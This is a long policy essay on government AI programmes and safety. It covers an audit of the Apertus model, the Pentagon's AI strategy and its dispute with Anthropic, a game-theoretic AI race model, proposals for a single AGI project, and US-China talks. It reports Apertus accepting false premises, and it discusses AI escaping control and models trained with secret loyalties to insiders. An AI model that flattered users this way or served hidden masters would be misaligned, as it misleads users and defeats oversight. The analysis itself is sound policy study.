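Apertus does far worse without UNICC's additions. Its developers reported that the base model complied with 31.9 percent of HarmBench's direct harmful requests. They leave jailbreak resistance to whoever deploys the model, and UNICC added filters that refuse harmful questions. A ministry that downloads Apertus gets it without those filters and has to build its own. The same problem can arise with any open-weight model that a government adapts, because whoever runs the model can remove or forget to add safeguards that a company would keep in place on its own servers.

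The larger gaps were in ordinary reliability. UNICC wants the system to decline questions that its documents cannot answer, because any answer would be a guess. The auditors tested this with 496 borderline questions and 200 unrelated trivia questions, and Apertus declined 49 to 51 percentage points less often than GPT-5. On questions that the documents could answer, Apertus scored 15 to 27 points lower on correctness, largely because it attached facts to the wrong project or source.

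Apertus was also too ready to agree, accepting the false premise in 92.7 percent of politically loaded questions that contained one. Some of those errors may have come from gaps in the model's knowledge, so the auditors looked separately at cases where it had answered correctly when the premise was true. In those cases, it still accepted the false version 53.3 percent of the time. The auditors detected no difference between left-leaning and right-leaning questions.

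None of this risks catastrophe, but for an institution that people trust, a confident wrong answer about a development loan is a realistic harm, and probably a more common one than a jailbreak. The audit is limited evidence about state-backed models in general because it covers one model in one application. It also does not qualify as an outside check, although UNICC and EPFL call it independent, because UNICC runs the system and EPFL helped to create Apertus. They did publish unflattering results along with their methods, which is more than most government deployments offer.

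### Private developers and the reach of the law

Companies do not set a high standard for governments to match. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had independent experts grade eight developers for its December 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five (xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) received grades in the D range. No company got better than a D on existential safety, which includes plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people.

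Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) is a Chinese developer whose shareholders include city investment funds. It did about as well on the index as Meta and xAI, which have no such shareholders. One company is too little evidence to show whether public shareholders make a developer more or less careful. The index also relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it may underrate a firm that tests thoroughly but publishes little.

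The higher-graded companies publish policies that name the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions that should follow if a model has them. The Genesis Mission's public documents contain no such policy. The usual objection to relying on these policies is that companies write them themselves and can rewrite them when a deadline approaches. Still, outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published policy, and most government programmes have no equivalent text that would allow this.

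Laws are starting to make some of these voluntary policies mandatory, mainly for companies. California's SB 53 places its main requirements on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A ministry does not have revenue in this sense. Most state-backed models would also be too small to meet California's compute threshold. South Korea's A.X K1, for example, used roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of that threshold.

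The American federal government also has protection from state AI laws. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and under the US constitution a state generally cannot regulate federal agencies. The Department of Energy could therefore train a frontier model without having to produce a safety framework under California or New York law. A company that sells a model to the department still has its own duties as a developer, so here too government programmes depend on private safety provisions.

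The European Union's AI Act binds public authorities as well as companies, so a welfare agency that uses AI to assess benefit claims has legal duties under it. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a private arms manufacturer or a defence ministry builds them. If a police force later uses a military system for civilian work, the Act applies to that use. The Act also excludes systems and models developed solely for scientific research.

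The EU's governments had a legal reason for the security exemption, since the EU treaties leave national security to member states. But the exemption leaves the law weakest where a failure could kill people directly. Any safety provisions for military AI have to come from the armed forces' own rules or their contracts with suppliers.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's approach in a memo issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

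In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Hegseth does not define the word, and he might have meant agreement among the department's offices, since the passage is about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools. Either way, he puts speed first, and the orders that follow are consistent with that.

The department is to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth makes this a primary criterion for buying them. That leaves the military little time for its own testing, and the developer will have tested the model for public use rather than for choosing targets. Hegseth also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It can therefore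 remove a check that is delaying a system, which is the opposite of a power to stop one.

The strategy requires one test of models, for "model objectivity", by which Hegseth means freedom from ideological "tuning". He gave the department's AI office 90 days to set the benchmarks. Under the heading of responsible AI, he writes that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department. This goes further than omitting fairness-focused safety, because a supplier that adjusted its model to reduce bias might now have to defend doing so. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) put the omission of ethics in its headline.

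Hegseth's comparison of risks has some basis. An army that adopts useful technology later than its opponent can lose soldiers as a result, and many of the planned uses are mundane. One project gives commercial chatbots to the department's three million civilian and military staff, and a faulty summary of a personnel form does little damage. The argument is much weaker for Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", because an error there could kill the wrong people before anyone noticed it.

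Other rules may fill some of the gap. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires realistic testing and review by senior officials. But it is department policy, not statute, so the new board appears able to waive parts of it. The January memo also has a classified annex, and its public text does not show how carefully individual units test particular systems.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

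Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's contract had two such limits, which barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, and the company had also built safeguards into the model.

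The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop its objections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials threatened to blacklist the company and perhaps use government powers to take the technology anyway. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He said it wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", and called this a "common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising military operations.

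Anthropic was already deeply involved in defence work, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that military decisions belong to the government. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run them. He objected to surveillance on the grounds of rights, and argued that some of it might be legal only because the law had not caught up with what AI can do. Anthropic said the Pentagon's last offer "made virtually no progress" on either point, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

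Since the Pentagon denied wanting either use, the two sides were arguing mostly about who should decide. The Pentagon holds that Congress, the courts and elected leaders set the limits on military force, and that a supplier should not add its own. A company's rules can be vague, and its executives don't answer to elected officials. Anthropic holds that a promise to obey the law gives little protection where the law has gaps, and that a developer knows better than its customer where a model is likely to fail. The Pentagon has the stronger case on democratic authority, but Anthropic has the stronger case on reliability, because a legal use can still be beyond what the model can safely do.

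After the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company sued in two courts. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported the first result in August. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban on the company.

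The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that it was reasonable to exclude a supplier that refused these uses, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly states its limits and enforces them is not a supply chain risk as the law defines it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

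The majority's safety concern is serious, because a model that stops working during an operation can get people killed, as can one that picks the wrong target. But Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its limits in advance, and a commander can plan around a known restriction more easily than an unknown fault. The ruling gives other suppliers a reason to drop such limits before negotiations begin. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

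Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the limits might not come back into use. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and was deploying frontier models tuned for military use, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

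## Does racing reduce safety, and would a single government project be safer?

Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. He was relying on a common belief about races, that a competitor who stops to be careful will lose to one who doesn't. Some people who hold this belief want governments to slow everyone down through laws and treaties. Others want the US government to win by bringing American developers into a single state-led project. To judge either policy, it helps to know how competition affects safety, and a short mathematical model from 2013 is still a good place to start.

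### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Only the first one matters. The model has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *μ* (mu) is the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
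- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, the loss a team feels when a rival wins. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its skill *c* minus its safety level *s*, and the highest score wins, so every precaution slows a team down. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but when *μ* is small, a mediocre team can overtake a good one by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

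The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This can happen because a laboratory may know its budget and staff very well without knowing how hard the problem is. Since all the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

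Suppose one team now lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*. (With two teams, that is the chance that the rival's capability falls in a gap of width *ε* within a range of width *μ*, and the answer is the same for any number of teams.) Winning is worth *s* on average and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains the difference, *se*, each time the cut turns a loss into a win. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*. At equilibrium the benefit equals the cost:

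*ε* × *se*/*μ* = *ε*/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever *μ* is at least *ne*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. Each team in a larger race is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never finish. Lowering enmity to *e* = 0.4 with two teams cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero, because the formula gives *s* = 1.25, which means full safety.

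In the 50 percent case, both teams would be better off if both took full precautions. Each has a one-in-two chance of winning and a one-in-two chance that its AI then works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. With full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double to 0.5. Neither team can achieve this alone, because a team that took full precautions while its rival did not would usually lose. An agreement would help both, provided each could trust the other to keep it.

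### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
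| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |

In every row, safety is highest when teams don't know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win by working carefully, so it loses little by taking risks. With two teams and full enmity, a team that knows its capability is *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The strongest possible team therefore chooses 0.5, the same level every team chooses when it doesn't know its capability, and weaker teams choose less.

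When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on the size of its lead, Δ, and the enmity between the teams, *e*. To overtake, the second team must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and a leader that sets its safety higher risks being overtaken. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster. The danger is greatest when two rivals are closely matched and know each other's capabilities.

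Secrecy can increase risk. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can get in the way of trust, and trust lowers enmity. With two teams at *e* = 0.4, the race is also safer when both teams know both capabilities than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can sometimes reduce risk. If skill matters much more than risk-taking (*μ* = 6, with *e* = 0.5) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and they seldom win against many rivals.

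These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e*. The model also treats every precaution as a delay, although some safety research makes a product better. It assumes a single winner, but the losers would probably build their own systems, and each of those could fail too. If five projects each carried an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 41 percent.

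There is some evidence that developers respond to competition as the model predicts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. However, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. If he is right, a company can resist competitive pressure, at least for a while.

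### When the competitors are states

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about "teams", and most teams at the frontier today are companies. A state would differ from a company in several ways, some of which would improve safety and some of which would reduce it.

Enmity is probably higher between states than between companies, because a government may fear for its independence if a rival state wins, whereas OpenAI or Google would lose customers to a rival company. The model caps enmity at *e* = 1, but Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Such hatred is hard to imagine between two software firms, though a little easier to imagine between two nuclear powers.

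States are better at both keeping and stealing secrets. A classified programme publishes no benchmark scores, but foreign intelligence services will work hard to find out how far it has got. This could be worse than either knowing nothing or knowing the truth, because each side may act on a wrong estimate. For example, a leader with full enmity and a true lead of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.5 if it knew its lead. If its spies report a lead of only 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.1, needlessly raising the risk from 50 to 90 percent.

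A government can be more patient than a company because it doesn't have to earn back its spending from customers, though a president may want a result before the next election. Most governments can't match the leading companies' budgets, so a race between states would in practice be a race between the United States and China.

A state's clearest advantage is that it can regulate its domestic rivals. A government can require every developer in the country to test its models more carefully, whereas a company can only ask its competitors to do so. In the two-team example, a law that held both teams to a safety level of 0.9 would cut the risk from 50 percent to 10 percent without changing who was likely to win. But the law would not bind foreign developers, so a government worried about them would still be in the original race, with a foreign competitor it cannot regulate.

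### Is there really a race?

Observers disagree about whether the United States and China are racing towards AGI. Both governments want to lead in AI, and American officials often call it a race. But the Genesis Mission is a science programme, and in both countries most frontier work is done by companies with commercial reasons to compete even if the two governments were on good terms.

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even when no race exists. Officials who believe a rival is racing will speed up their own program, the rival will notice, and the belief will come true. Such talk also makes caution look like surrender, so it becomes harder to argue for safety rules or for working with the other side. They wanted researchers and governments to describe AI as a shared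 project with shared benefits.

The history of the atomic bomb supports part of this warning. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been. The project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. She sees a similar pattern in Western estimates of Chinese AI. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", although later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends.

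China has good models, and American officials have reasons to care about that, so the rivalry would remain even if governments stopped calling it a race. The warning against race language matters most when officials make large, risky decisions with poor information about the other side, because mistakenly believing that a race is close is then as dangerous as being in a close race.

A different objection is that there is a race, and that the safest outcome is to win it by a wide margin. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains the reasoning. The further ahead a country is, the less it needs to hurry, so moving faster now can give it time to pause later. The best time to pause would be between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the danger first becomes existential and safety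 research on real systems is most useful.

The race model supports this argument. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, so doubling the lead doubles the level of safety. But a real leader might not use its lead to be more careful. Forethought worries that a government that had justified its project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop, even if it had time to. The rival may also speed up in response, in which case both sides would reach the dangerous stage sooner without the lead having grown.

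### The case for a single state project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official proposal for a state project in November 2024. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The measures it proposed were closer to industrial policy than to a secret government laboratory. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch long-term contracting powers and money for leading AI and data centre companies, and to give the sector priority for scarce supplies. Congress has not created such a programme. A year later, the Genesis Mission also used the Manhattan Project comparison, but without the goal of acquiring AGI.

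Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case in June 2024 in a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become so important to national security that the US government would take charge of it by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it should. In his view, companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and a private chief executive should not control a technology as militarily important as nuclear weapons. He also argued that a safe path to superintelligence needs a comfortable lead, since a country only two months ahead would not have time to stop and fix a problem. He imagined the main laboratories joining a common effort under government direction, in an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to outright nationalisation.

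Security is the strongest argument for a single government project. Anyone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run it without the developer's safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to keep weights from well-resourced states without government help. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. Smaller groups, such as terrorists, would also find it harder to get a dangerous model.

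Ending competition at home would also allow one project to set a single threshold for halting work, without the risk that a less careful American company would carry on and take the market. Competing companies find it hard to set a common one voluntarily. Critics of centralisation also say that a government project would be slow and bureaucratic, though people who think AI is advancing too fast to control would see that as an advantage.

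### The case against it

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising Western AGI development would do more harm than good. It expects a modest gain in safety at home, because teams inside one project may still compete with each other and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. A single project would also lose most of the safety benefits of competition. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to make safer products where customers can tell the difference.

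The effect on China is harder to predict. A merged American project would have more computing power in one place, which should extend its lead. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and Forethought thinks it could do this faster than the United States. China might also try harder to steal the model, or slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

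The race model gives a rough idea of how much this reaction matters. Suppose two American developers and one Chinese developer compete with *μ* = 1, enmity *e* = 0.5 and no information about capabilities. Each chooses a safety level of two-thirds, and the risk of disaster is 33 percent. If the two American developers merge and nothing else changes, the developers choose full safety and the risk falls to zero. If the merger frightens China and enmity rises to 1, the risk is 50 percent. The merger reduces risk only if enmity stays below 0.75. If more American developers merge, the gain is larger and enmity would have to rise further to cancel it. The calculation ignores the extra capability of the merged team, but it shows why people who agree on the benefits of fewer competitors can still disagree about a Manhattan Project.

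China might also respond to a US project with sabotage, as well as by speeding up its own work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it gain permanent dominance. It would begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, move on to physical attacks on data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it could keep the peace, because a state that knows its project would be sabotaged has little reason to seek dominance. On this view, an openly declared Manhattan Project for AGI is about the worst choice, because it reveals the bid for dominance and gives the rival an obvious target.

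Deterrence of this kind is unlikely to be stable. Each side would have to see what the other was building and agree, at least roughly, on what counted as going too far. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that everyone can recognise, but a data centre that trains a superintelligence may look the same as one that trains a customer service model. A state that expected an attack might also take fewer precautions in order to finish before it came. The argument is more persuasive as a warning about how rivals would react than as a plan for coexisting with them.

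Concentrated power is a risk regardless of China. With several companies, customers can switch, outside experts can compare systems, and no single group controls all the most capable models. If one project tied closely to the president replaced them, a small number of people could keep the best AI for themselves. Forethought is especially concerned about secret loyalties, where insiders train a model to serve them instead of the public. Without rival developers, fewer people would be able to discover this. In the extreme case, a small group could use the system to seize power permanently. Rules could limit these risks, but Forethought doubts that a project powerful enough to ignore the rules would keep obeying them.

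How much weight to give the danger of a coup depends largely on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and at that level one can reasonably worry more about a coup. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept a lot of concentrated power in return for a slower and more careful project. The two sides also disagree about security. If a government can protect several companies as well as one project, the best argument for merging them is much weaker.

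Some supporters of a single project say the debate is pointless because rising training costs will leave only one developer anyway. Forethought replies that high costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, for example, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit.

Some options fall between one project and many. Forethought suggests a central project that does only the initial training and safety tests, then must share models close to its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing AI but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second option is more attractive as long as the approving body has real power to refuse, because it keeps most of the benefit of a common safety threshold without putting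 every model under one organization's control.

### Seven safety features for a government project

Forethought concludes that the difference between good and bad versions of a project is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts to recommend seven features for a good version. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but notes that it might do so without buying any company. Read literally, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, would allow the government to take priority on contracts and chips until nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute how far those powers go.

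1. **Reporting of dangers.** Technical teams report to the leadership on a regular schedule, each time they scale up a model's computing by a set amount, and whenever it shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings travel by a channel like CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the delivery of critical messages to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagree with a decision can challenge it anonymously through a representative.
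2. **Rules for pausing.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run through one designated contact, and longer pauses need more senior approval. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. The president can also order a halt.
3. **A board with legal power.** Civilian experts on AI risk, with authority from Congress, decide whether the project may train a larger model or use a new one internally. At set checkpoints the technical team must present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, and a supermajority of the board must accept it.
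4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** An audit team checks whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. A separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and has no part in managing the project, so it has less reason to make the number look good.
5. **A geopolitics division.** This office tracks foreign progress and prepares for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of a model or a coup by insiders. It stays apart from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
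6. **A verification project.** A national laboratory develops ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement on AI, possibly with controls built into the chips.
7. **A plan for automated research.** Once AI systems can do AI research, the project limits their authority and caps how much they may speed up the work. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

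A project with all seven would have far stronger safety provisions than any government programme has published so far. It would require testing, set a threshold for halting, name people with the power to halt, and fund safety work. Outside checks are its weak point. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general and reports to Congress, but an AGI project would be highly classified, so independent researchers would see very little of it and the public would mostly have to trust the board.

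The features also conflict with the usual reason for having a project, which is to build AGI before China does. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to pause, perhaps for a long time. She thinks it should be ready to give up the race if the evidence shows that AGI can't be built safely. A government that had spent billions on the race would find that very difficult. Congress could help by giving the board its powers at the start, before there was a nearly finished model to argue over.

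### The 2026 calls for nationalisation

In 2026 the idea of public control moved from specialist papers into ordinary politics. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that it "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". The debate earlier that year over government shares in AI companies had been mostly about money, but Ackerman is concerned with power and counts people's freedom and lives among the things at risk.

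Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, opposed these calls in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that every big advance in information technology eventually leads someone to demand central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick mocked the administration for wanting shareholdings in companies after the same people had spent years calling Democrats socialists.

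Thierer is right that such demands are common, but that doesn't mean they are always wrong. Governments did take control of nuclear weapons, and few people would want a start-up to control them. Nationalisation is a weak safety measure because ownership alone determines very little about how AI is developed. A government could own every leading developer and let them compete as before, or run them all as one project with none of the seven features. Ackerman makes a serious argument that nobody should hold this much private power, but the same worry applies to a president who controls all the companies at once. A law that required tests and let an independent regulator stop a release would do more for safety than a change of ownership.

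### The US-China talks of 2026

Both a single Western project and a publicly owned industry would leave the race with China in place. In the race model, the way out is for the competitors to trust each other more or agree on a higher level of safety. The US and Chinese governments discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. The new round of talks they opened in September 2026 is the best recent evidence on whether they can do either.

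Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted more openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out American export controls on advanced chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Those controls are among the main things China wants to change, so the two sides started with an easier subject.

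In public, however, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would help China catch up. On the morning of his White House meeting with Xi Jinping on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg suggests that this let Beijing look like the responsible party. Xi gave up little by saying it, since he did not commit China to any particular limit.

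At the summit, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. This match is better evidence of what they agreed than one side's account of the conversation would be. But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

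Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent described a somewhat larger plan in which the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target for an hour or that he presses a button every few seconds.

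An incident channel could still do some good. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese computers, a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the attack for an act of war. Regular contact may also reduce enmity, which matters a great deal in the race model. Because the channel would be used to report accidents, not how capable each side's models are, it need not cause the harm that Armstrong and colleagues found in shared information. Sharing test methods is probably safe for the same reason, as long as both sides keep their scores private.

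The governments have not agreed to slow down, or to take any precaution that would delay either of them. To do that, each would need to know that the other was keeping its word. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to build up to this when he spoke to the Security Council on 23 September. Governments would start with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to check each other's compliance.

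Checking compliance with limits on AI training is the hard part. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace of whether the machines had been training a forbidden model. She therefore favours chips that could report or block certain uses, and cites one estimate that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concentrated work. Rivals have worked together on verification before. In 1988, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union ran joint experiments on measuring underground nuclear tests so that they could verify a treaty they had signed in 1974.

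A more ambitious option is for the rivals to build AGI together. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how governments might run one and whether they should. Including China would remove a competitor that a purely Western project would still face. But it would also require far more trust than the two governments have shown so far, and it would concentrate power even further. For now, a treaty that both sides can verify looks more realistic, and work on verification could begin before either government is ready to sign.

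## How often do national AI strategies mention safety, and in which sense?

Nobody knows how often national AI strategies mention safety. Researchers have compared the strategies many times, but the largest comparisons counted ethics, regulation or security rather than safety, which only partly overlaps with them. A 2026 study of African strategies did rate safety, and gave almost half the countries a low rating. No study appears to have measured how many strategies mention existential risk or loss of human control.

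### Four large comparisons

Four comparisons cover 31 to 56 countries each, and none uses safety as a category. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* looks for five intended outcomes in each plan and checks them against other evidence about the country. *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023) sorts the planned government actions in 31 strategies into 13 functions of the state. *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, by Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023), applies a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together, to documents from 54 countries. The fourth is Antoine and Chalmers' 56-country study.

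| Comparison | Documents | Categories or words closest to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | 34 national plans | Algorithmic ethics; AI governance |
| *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* | 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 | Ethics; regulation; national security |
| Singh and colleagues | 54 national plans and about 160 related documents | No categories set in advance; "cybersecurity", "trustworthy" and "harm" among the leading words |
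| Antoine and Chalmers | Latest strategies of 56 countries | Ethics; regulation |

The most common aims in the Brookings sample were more AI research and better access to data. Democracies paid more attention to ethics and governance than authoritarian states did. Less technically advanced democracies, such as India, Lithuania and Uruguay, were more likely to address these subjects than the leading ones. These results don't show which kind of safety a country meant, because "governance" could cover either a rule against biased hiring software or a rule for halting a dangerous training run.

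A follow-up, Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, rated 34 countries high, medium or low on six attributes. The attribute closest to safety was algorithmic management. Strategies in its medium group covered only two of its four components, bias and transparency, so a country could earn that rating mainly for fairness measures. The United States rated high on all six attributes and Canada low on all six. Yet *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) points out that Canada requires risk assessments and human oversight for automated decisions in its public sector.

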